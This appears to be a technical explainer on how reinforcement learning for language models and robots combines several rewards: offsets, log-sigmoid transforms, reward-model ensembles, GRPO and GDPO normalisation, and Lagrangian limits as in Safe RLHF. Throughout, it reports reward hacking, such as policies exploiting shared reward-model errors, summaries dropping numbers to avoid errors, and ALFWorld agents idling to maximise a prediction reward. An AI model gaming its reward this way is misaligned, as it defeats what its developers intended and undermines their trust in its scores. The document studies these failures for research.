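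If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, it gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 7 from every score on another leaves all the losses unchanged. A score of 3 may therefore belong to a poor answer on one prompt and an excellent one on another, and a negative score doesn't mean the answer breaks a requirement.

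### What the offsets do to a minimum and a sum

Suppose one model scores helpfulness and another harmlessness. On some prompt, answer P gets (4, −1) and answer Q gets (1.5, 1.5). Ranking answers by their lower score puts Q first, by 1.5 to −1. Adding 4 to every harmlessness score on that prompt would fit the judges' choices equally well, but P would then have (4, 3) and Q (1.5, 5.5), so P would rank first, by 3 to 1.5.

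The sum is more robust. P and Q tie at 3 before the change and at 7 after it, because an offset shifts the totals for all answers to a prompt by the same amount. But that 7 can't be compared with a total from another prompt, or with a fixed cut-off like the one in Llama 2's safety switch, unless something determines the offsets.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when reward models have different offsets. They add a small multiple of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the loss, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. A score of zero then roughly means that an answer is typical of those the judges saw, so an unsafe answer can still score above zero if all of those were unsafe.

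### Subtract a reference, then take the log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give zero a meaning by choosing a reference answer for each prompt and each requirement. For harmlessness it can be a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". The combined signal is

$$\sum_i \ln \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

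The subtraction cancels the offset, and σ turns the difference into the probability that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on different requirements are independent for a given prompt and answer, this total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is preferred to every reference.

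Suppose the scores of P and Q are already relative to their references.

| Answer | Scores | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid of each | Total | Probability of beating both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, −1) | 3 | −0.02, −1.31 | −1.33 | 26% |
| Q | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | −0.20, −0.20 | −0.40 | 67% |

P's high helpfulness no longer makes up for its poor harmlessness, because no requirement can contribute more than 0. A requirement contributes −0.69 when the answer is exactly at its reference, so further improvement on it can add at most 0.69. Within that limit, a high score on one requirement can still offset a low score on another. An answer with scores of (10, −1) totals −1.31 and outranks one that equals both references, which totals −1.39. Far below the references, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the rule behaves like a plain sum again. For example, (−3, −7) and (−5, −5)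 total −10.05 and −10.01.

The totals are always negative, so their sign cannot be used to judge an answer. A total above −0.69 guarantees that the answer would beat each reference more often than not, but an answer can also do so with a lower total. For example, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of beating the reference on each of two requirements totals −1.02.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. Such training usually includes a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's answer probabilities drift from those of the starting model. The researchers varied the penalty and counted how often an answer beat the starting model's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every amount of drift. They attribute the gain at low drift mainly to the "both" effect.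 At high drift, the weighted sum also led to *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. The grader was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors it shared with the smaller reward models.

Both steps were necessary. On helpfulness alone, subtracting a reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw reward.

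The designer still has to decide how much each requirement matters, now by choosing the references. If the reference for helpfulness is low, answers soon have little left to gain on helpfulness, and training concentrates on harmlessness. For the combined training, the researchers set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers, after finding that the plain sum worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness.

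### Confidence as a hidden weight

A reward model is *calibrated* if judges prefer an answer 80 per cent of the time when the model predicts 80 per cent. Accuracy tests don't measure this, because they depend only on which answer the model scores higher.

Suppose the harmlessness model is overconfident and doubles every score difference. It still ranks all answers in the same order, but P now scores (4, −2) and Q scores (1.5, 3). Their plain sums, previously tied, are now 2 and 4.5. In a sum, doubling a model's confidence has the same effect as doubling its weight. Changing the units of a robot's margins has a similar effect. The log-sigmoid totals also change, to −2.15 and −0.25, and no longer correspond to the true probabilities.

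In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the labels, which are the same whether a judge is 51 or 99 per cent sure. They recommend collecting the judges' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label.

### Later transformations

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues' *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) is the most direct follow-up with a safety reward. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, after doubling each harmlessness score below zero and replacing each score r above zero with ln(r + 1). Compared with a model trained on the plain sum, theirs won 75 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons that didn't end in a tie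 and 52 per cent of those on helpfulness. Ties made up 55 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons.

The model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards had learned to score well on each reward model separately. When asked about hot dog toppings, it replied with compliments, a smiley and a notice that it was not a doctor, but suggested no toppings.

The result is promising but sensitive to the settings. With the logarithm but without the doubling, the model won only 7 per cent of untied helpfulness comparisons, because it kept evading questions. The method also uses one threshold for all prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues use a separate reference for each. That threshold is zero, but pairwise comparisons don't determine the offsets of the scores learned from them, so the same settings may not suit another reward model.

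*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the probability σ(r − r_ref), rather than its logarithm, as the reward and averages it over several reference answers, which keeps a single reward between 0 and 1. Adding such probabilities across requirements would be risky, because a disastrous score on one requirement could lower the total by no more than 1. An answer with scores of (4, −10) relative to the reference would get 0.98 and beat one with (−1, −1), which would get 0.54. The log-sigmoid totals are −10.02 and −2.63, which puts the disastrous answer last.

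### Uncertainty and conflict

So far each requirement has had one model, but developers also train several models of the *same* requirement, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that their errors differ. If five safety models disagree about an answer, its safety is uncertain. A helpfulness model and a safety model, however, may both be right when they disagree, because an answer can be helpful but unsafe.

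Suppose two helpfulness models and two safety models score two answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness models | Safety models |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Y | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

The models agree that X is helpful and unsafe, so a developer should reject or rewrite it. For Y, the developer should ask a person. But both answers have the same four scores, two 3s and two −1s, so any rule that ignores which model gave which score treats them alike, whether it uses the mean, the minimum or the variance. The developer can distinguish the two cases by first pooling the scores within each requirement and recording their spread.

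A single reward model can also hide conflict. Suppose three judges care most about accuracy, brevity and safety respectively, and rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that no scores can fit such a cycle. Each two-to-one preference requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, but the gaps around a loop must add up to zero. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score. An ensemble trained on plenty of such data would agree on the tie, and its low disagreement would look like certainty. A more detailed model doesn't help, because it distinguishes more answers and therefore exposes more cycles. Asking judges about one requirement at a time removes this cycle if they agree within each requirement.

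### Ways to pool an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: the mean, the worst score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Hahami and colleagues later showed that all three are limits or approximations of one formula, a soft minimum:

$$-\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

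This is log-sum-exp with an average in place of the sum. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The table uses β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5.

| Rule | All five models give 2 | Four give 2, one gives 8 | Four give 2, one gives −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
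| Worst score | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2 | 0.32 | −2.08 |
| Soft minimum | 2 | 2.22 | −2.40 |

In the middle column, one model's score rises from 2 to 8 and the variance-penalised score falls to 0.32, which is lower than any of the five models' scores and therefore lower than any weighted average of them. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because five scores give too little information about the shape of the distribution to support a finer method. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent with five models.

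### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers. They then trained five models with 44 million parameters each on the labels, changing only the random seed between them. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

The first experiments used *best-of-n* selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with n up to 12,500. Measured by the large model's scores, ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selection by the mean eventually made the answers worse, but selection by the worst score or with the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules still needed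 a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and made five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. The reward models' accuracies on ordinary test pairs were within about a percentage point of one another. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

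Combining reward models helped most when they had been pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with five pretrained separately. Averaging the reward models' scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, while taking the minimum score was worse overall.

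But no pooling rule can correct an error that all the models share, and the policies also exploited errors of this kind. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the helpfulness answers in the human data, but roughly half after training, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid numerical errors.

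### What later work has changed

The 2026 results mostly support the second, more cautious study. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a pooled reward is close to the true one, the gains from training carry over to the true one. Shared errors keep the pooled reward from getting close. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned mathematics from the average verdict of four judges, itself and three language models from other developers. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the average verdict kept improving, so drawing the judges from different model families did not prevent the decline.

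Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. They also measure how many independent judges a panel is worth. If J judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). Four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

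In a test on school mathematics, a weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five judges scored the answers to pick one. For about 37 per cent of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Picking the answer with the highest mean score found a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, and picking the one with the highest minimum score did so for 10.8 per cent. No rule was reliably better than the mean. The full panel beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

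None of these ensemble experiments pooled safety models. The nearest evidence comes from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which found that ten identically trained reward models disagreed on the same answers across several test sets, including one on safety. This confirms that there is uncertainty to measure, but not that penalising it makes a policy safer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared methods for estimating such uncertainty and found that the best one varied from case to case.

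Detecting a shared error takes evidence from outside the panel. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer. For open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab tried two more reward models from different families as outside references. The two models' scores correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on the open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

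## What the training algorithm does to the combined signal

A combining rule gives each answer one number, which the training algorithm then converts into an advantage. Very different numbers can become the same advantage, so the conversion discards information beyond what the combining rule already discarded.

The usual algorithm for training language models on several rewards is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it does the following:

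1. Sample a group of answers from the model, often eight or sixteen.
2. Score each answer on every reward and add up the scores.
3. Subtract the group's average total from each total.
4. Divide the results by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the totals spread around their average.

So an answer with total Rᵢ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

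The earlier example of four answers with rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 stopped after step 3, with advantages of 2, 0, 0 and −2. Step 4 divides these by 1.63, which gives 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Rewards of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 give exactly the same advantages. This is useful when the scale of a reward is unknown, but it also means a large improvement and a tiny one can produce the same update.

### Six pairs of totals, two updates

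Liu and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two answers and two pass/fail rewards. Each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals if the order doesn't matter. The last column shows their method, GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
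| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |

When GRPO compares two answers, it divides by the standard deviation of their total rewards, so credit depends only on which total is higher. An answer that beats its rival on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward and has the higher total. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the other scores 0.1 and 0.91. The totals are 1.00 and 1.01, and the second answer gets as much credit as it would for a much larger lead.

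GDPO gives 1.4142 because each of the two rewards contributes 0.7071. It then normalises the sums again across the whole training batch, so that the updates don't grow as a designer adds rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues overstate the benefit of GDPO in one case. Suppose there are three answers, of which the first two pass only reward A and the third passes only reward B. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. Reward A does give advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, but reward B gives exactly the opposite, so the sums are zero again.

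### The proof for graded rewards

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to rewards that can take any value. They train models to write image captions, with separate rewards for accuracy, coverage of what a reference caption mentions, and good writing.

With the rest of the group fixed, the group's mean and standard deviation depend only on one answer's total reward, and so does that answer's advantage. Any two reward profiles with the same total would therefore give the answer the same advantage. If GDPO normalises each reward first, the advantage is instead a sum of separate functions, one for each reward, and two profiles with equal totals will usually give different advantages.

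In one example, two answers score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18) on two requirements. If a third answer scores either (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.9), GRPO gives it the same advantage, 1.37. Normalising each requirement's scores separately gives it 0.34 and 0.27 respectively.

Separate normalisation does distinguish the two profiles, but it ranks (0.9, 0.3) higher because of how the two competing answers happened to score, not because anyone decided that profile was better. It still produces one number per answer, so many profiles must share each value. The proof shows only that these groups of profiles differ from GRPO's.

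### How much it helps in practice

Liu and colleagues first compared the algorithms on tool calling, where a model has to request the right function with the right arguments. One reward scored the call's correctness from −3 to 3, and another scored its format as 0 or 1. The results are averages, in per cent, over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
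|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

For a model with 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

The third row tests whether dropping step 4 is enough. Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific reason may be the difference in reward scales. The format reward has only a sixth of the range of the correctness reward, so it has little effect on most updates. When all four answers tie on correctness and differ only in format, the division in step 4 scales the format difference up to full size. Without the division, those groups give only a weak push towards the right format.

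The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens, using three models and five test sets. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and test set, less accurate in 4 and equal in 1, and it produced fewer over-long answers in all 15. The largest gap in accuracy was on AIME problems with the smallest model, which scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 with GRPO. The untrained model scored 29.8, so on that test GDPO mostly avoided the loss of accuracy seen with GRPO. This model's training curves show that both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

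In coding tasks with rewards for passing tests and staying short, GDPO's programs passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests on the four test sets. With a third reward for running without errors, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer over-long answers on all four.

Other groups have had mixed results. The biggest effect was in Ye and colleagues' captioning experiment. When they summed the rewards before normalising, a 3-billion-parameter model's DCScore, which measures how correct and complete captions are, fell from 43.3 before training to 38.0. Normalising the rewards separately raised it to 52.0, and the pattern was the same on two other benchmarks. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report an accuracy gain of about 2 per cent over GRPO on questions about images.

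*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with GRPO and GDPO on code at four model sizes. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 at the largest. The paper's own method beat both at every size, and beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Like GRPO, it adds the rewards first, and it changes only the number that the algorithm divides by, so two answers in a group with the same total still get the same advantage. This is evidence that distinguishing between answers with equal totals is not the main reason such methods help. How strongly the algorithm updates on each group may matter at least as much.

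### Normalisation changes the weights

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on all the rewards at once. Hu and colleagues note that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward on a large scale can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91 per cent of the variance. Rewards that rise together increase the spread, which shrinks the update. If rewards conflict, as helpfulness and safety sometimes do, they can nearly cancel, and the division magnifies the small difference that remains.

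GRPO makes the weights on requirements hard to adjust. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a requirement's effective weight is its written weight times the standard deviation of its score, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Raising one weight changes the total's standard deviation, and therefore the effective weight of every other requirement. Normalising each score before adding them up removes this dependence.

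But GDPO introduces another distortion, because the relative weight it gives each requirement depends on how many answers in the group fail it. Suppose a designer gives safety a weight of 4 and style a weight of 1, both pass/fail, and the model writes eight answers. If one answer is unsafe and four have poor style, GDPO makes the difference between safe and unsafe count about 6 times as much as the difference between good and poor style. If four are unsafe and one has poor style, the ratio falls to about 2.6, so safety counts for less relative to style in the group with more unsafe answers. GRPO keeps the ratio at 4 in both groups.

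Normalising each reward separately also removes any importance the designer expressed through the reward's size, unless they weight the normalised scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes four failed attempts with GDPO variants. It attributes the first failure, in a run with five separately normalised rewards, to the other rewards diluting the signal for correctness, and recommends giving the secondary rewards only to correct answers. These runs are weak evidence against GDPO, since one of them also ran out of memory.

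### When all eight answers fail, and when one does

If all eight answers break a pass/fail rule, they all get the same score on it, so the rule contributes nothing to the update under either algorithm. The other rewards still affect the update, so a model that writes eight dangerous answers to a prompt may learn to write more answers like the best-formatted one.

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, call this problem *mean-centering blindness*, because a group that meets every rule and a group that breaks every rule look the same after subtraction. They mix the usual advantage with one that has a fixed reference point:

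$$\delta = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r - 0.5)$$

where C is the number of rules in the prompt and r is the share of them that the answer meets. With four rules, an answer that breaks them all gets −2 even if the rest of the group does too. Pushing down every sampled failure makes other answers more likely, and some of those may pass. The full method, which also samples answers at different levels of randomness and penalises failures more heavily, raised the share of prompts with every rule met by up to 5 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B. The reference point of one half is lenient, however. An answer that breaks one rule out of four still gets +1, which may be fine for a word limit but not for a safety rule.

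If only one of the eight answers breaks a rule, the pass/fail scores have an average of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.354, so that answer's advantage on the rule is −2.47 and the other seven get 0.35 each. Graded margins give the same advantages when the other seven margins are equal. For example, if seven runs of the warehouse robot have a distance margin of 0.1, the eighth gets −2.47 whether its margin is −0.01 (it came two centimetres too close) or −1 (it hit somebody). If the other seven margins vary, severity has some influence, but no advantage in a group of n can exceed (n − 1)/√n in size, which is 2.47 for a group of eight.

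Other rewards can therefore outweigh a separately normalised safety score, however serious the breach. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, takes safety out of the sum and gives any run with a safety violation a fixed negative advantage at every turn in place of its performance score. Good performance elsewhere can't offset this penalty, which applies even when every run in the group has a violation. However, the penalty is the same for minor and serious violations.

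### A reward of 0.1 that took over training

The division does the most damage when the main reward is the same for every attempt and only a minor reward varies. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models as agents on household tasks in a text simulator, ALFWorld. Finishing a task earned 10 and failing earned 0. The agents also got a *shaping reward*, meant to guide learning along the way, for predicting what they would observe next. It could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1.

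Often all four attempts at a task failed, which left the shaping reward as the main difference between them. If its coefficient is λ and the attempts' prediction scores are sᵢ, with average s̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

The coefficient cancels, so making the shaping reward smaller doesn't weaken it. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. With each, the advantages in failed groups reached magnitudes of 7 to 9, and the success rate ended at 1 per cent or less. Those advantages can exceed 2.47 because the software normalises over every step of all four attempts, which gives up to 200 numbers and a ceiling of about 14. The collapsed agents had found a predictable place and stayed there, so they predicted their next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps without finishing anything.

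The table shows success rates towards the end of training for the model with 4 billion parameters.

| Shaping reward | Normalisation | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No | GRPO | 49.5 |
| Yes | GRPO | 1.0 |
| Yes | Subtract the mean, no division | 51.6 |
| No | Subtract the mean, no division | 52.6 |
| Yes | GRPO, dropping groups where every attempt failed | 39.6 |
| Yes | Each reward separately, as in GDPO | 31.2 |

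Removing the division prevented the collapse, though the shaping reward then had no measurable benefit. Separate normalisation also prevented the collapse, but success stayed well below the baseline, and a second run reached 42.2. Wang describes separate normalisation as a capped version of the same amplifier, because it also scales small differences in the shaping reward up to a standard size.

Dropping the division made training work in ALFWorld but ruined the format score in the tool-calling experiment. Both results make sense if the division gives a full-strength update to whatever still varies when every attempt gets the same main reward. In tool calling, that was the format, which the designers wanted and a model can't get right by avoiding the task, but in ALFWorld it was a proxy that an agent could maximise by doing nothing useful. To know which case applies, a designer has to check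 what the update rewards when every attempt fails.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *LightningRL* with rewards for accuracy and speed. When all the answers to a prompt were wrong, the speed reward dominated the total. They discard such prompts and sample new ones, and without this filter training eventually collapsed. With the filter, though, the model gets no training on the prompts it handles worst until at least one sampled answer is correct.

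### The order of averaging

Training also averages over many answers, and the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the combining rule. The coin-tossing robot from the section on weighted sums switches at random between the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1). The minimum of its average scores is 0.5, but the average of its minimums is 0, because it scores 0 on one requirement in every run.

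The minimum of the averages is never lower than the average of the minimums, so averaging first can make a policy look better but never worse. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that a weighted sum gives the same result in either order. This is one reason people used to sums may overlook the difference.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example in which one policy averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and another averages only 1. The first policy is better for someone who cares about long-run totals, yet its combined score is zero in every episode. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging each objective across runs before combining them if the user benefits from many runs together, and combining the objectives within each run before averaging if the user depends on a single run. Averaging first therefore suits a warehouse's monthly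 energy budget, while combining first suits a pedestrian's safety.

GRPO scores each answer before averaging, so the minimum across requirements can be taken for each answer first. That is the right order for safety. Dashboards often average each requirement across answers instead. If half the answers meet rule A and half meet rule B, anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent could meet both, and the two averages don't show the actual share.

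*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that a designer can apply the rule either at each step of a run or to the run's totals. If a two-step run has the profiles (1, 0) and then (0, 1), taking the minimum at each step and adding the results gives 0, while taking the minimum of the totals gives 1.

### A minimum over time

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms for robots usually learn the value of each situation from the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value now equal to the reward at this step plus the average value of the next situation. This works because the total reward is a sum, so rewards already received don't affect which action is best next. An "always" requirement depends on the lowest margin of the run, which isn't a sum, so margins from earlier steps can affect which action is best next.

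Suppose the robot can take a slow route that always has a margin of 0.2, or a shortcut with a margin equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.1. If its lowest margin so far is 0.6, the shortcut gives an average final minimum of 0.25, which beats the slow route's 0.2. If its lowest margin so far is 0, the slow route keeps the minimum at 0, while the shortcut lowers the average to −0.05. The best choice therefore depends on what happened earlier, even when the robot's position and options are the same.

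GRPO avoids the difficulty by scoring a finished answer as a whole, as Li, Vasile and Belta did when they rewarded entire robot runs. An algorithm that learns step by step needs the missing history. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a record of past rewards to the description of the situation, which turns the objective into an ordinary sum. For a minimum, the record is the lowest margin so far, and each new reward is the change in that record. In the five-step run from the section on the minimum, the distance margins were 2.0, 1.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The new rewards are 2.0, −0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.5, the lowest margin.

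Any algorithm that maximizes a sum of rewards can use these rewards, but with two drawbacks. Many such algorithms give later rewards less weight, and if each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before, the total comes to 0.70 instead of 0.5. Shadowing also remains. Once the robot has come too close to someone, it loses no more reward by staying at that distance.

The alternative is to change the Bellman equation. For tasks where only the highest reward counts, *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the sum of the current reward and the expected future value with the larger of the two. *To the Max* (2024) also derives a new equation for such tasks, because current algorithms use the Bellman equation to train the networks that estimate value.

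If the same replacement is made with a minimum, the equation takes the smaller of the current margin and the expected future margin, which brings back the problem with the order of averaging. Suppose the current margin is 0.3 and the lowest future margin is equally likely to be 1.0 or −0.4. The expected future margin is 0.3, so the equation gives 0.3. But the lowest margin over the whole run is either 0.3 or −0.4, which averages to −0.05, and the robot breaks the requirement in half of its runs.

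## Training with the requirements kept apart

A designer can also keep the scores separate until the update. To do this, the designer can set limits on some requirements and maximise another, rank the requirements by importance, or look for updates that improve all of them at once.

### Limits instead of weights

Suppose the warehouse robot should deliver as quickly as possible while coming too close to people on at most 1 per cent of its runs. The designer sets that limit and doesn't have to decide how many seconds of delay a near miss is worth. The task is to maximise a policy's average reward, J_R, while keeping its average *cost*, J_C (a score that rises as behaviour gets worse), at or below the limit, d.

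The usual method adds a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, and works with the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any policy, the worst case is the λ that makes L smallest. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy stays within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. So the policy with the best worst case is the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

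Training alternates between two steps. The first holds λ fixed and improves the policy. Since λd is then a constant, the policy maximises the average of R − λC, which is a weighted sum. The second step changes the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 0.01, a step size α of 10 and near misses on 5 per cent of runs, λ rises by 0.4 per round. It keeps rising until near misses drop below 1 per cent, and then it falls.

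The requirements are therefore combined into one signal again, but the algorithm now finds the weights. This helps the designer because "1 per cent of runs" is meaningful on its own, unlike "a weight of 4".

Like the weighted sum, this method can fail to select a balanced policy. Suppose the three earlier policies, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), are subject to a requirement that the second score average at least 0.4. The balanced policy meets that limit, but no λ selects it. While training selects the first specialist, λ rises until it passes 1, and training switches to the second. Then λ falls until training switches back. The average over this alternation can meet the limit, but engineers deploy only the specialist that training stopped on.

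### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Judges compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Asking separate questions made the judges more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when asked for one overall preference.

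The safety labels also set the zero point of the cost model's scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. An extra loss term, −ln σ(s·C), pushes the cost C above zero for harmful answers (s = 1) and below zero for harmless ones (s = −1). The cost model still combines 14 categories of harm into one number, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.

Alpaca-7B was trained for three rounds, with new prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The share of its answers that human judges marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and judges also found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 did as well as λ, which changed during training. The Lagrangian is also a weighted sum, so the advantage presumably comes from adjusting the weight. A weight that suits a model whose answers are half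 harmful is too large later in training. Testing more fixed weights in that range might have narrowed the gap.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides its whole training loss by 1 + λ, which keeps the total weight at 1. At λ = 9, safety has 90 per cent of that weight.

Girgis and colleagues combined limits with GRPO and tested the combination on a harder version of the NAVSIM driving benchmark. They allowed each kind of serious violation in at most 1 per cent of scenes and maximised a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar scores. The table shows results on real scenes held out from training, where the best possible score is 1.

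| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Limits of 1 per cent | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the car made more progress but left the road more often. The overall score is a product with vetoes, and training directly on it lowered it, probably because every vetoed run scores zero. Training with limits worked best, although the car made less progress than before.

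However, the limits did not hold on these scenes. The car left the drivable area in 7.2 per cent of them and caused a collision in 4.3 per cent. On synthetic scenes that tested whether it could recover from a bad position, the figures were 17.0 and 14.7 per cent. A limit constrains only the average over the training situations, so it may not hold in others.

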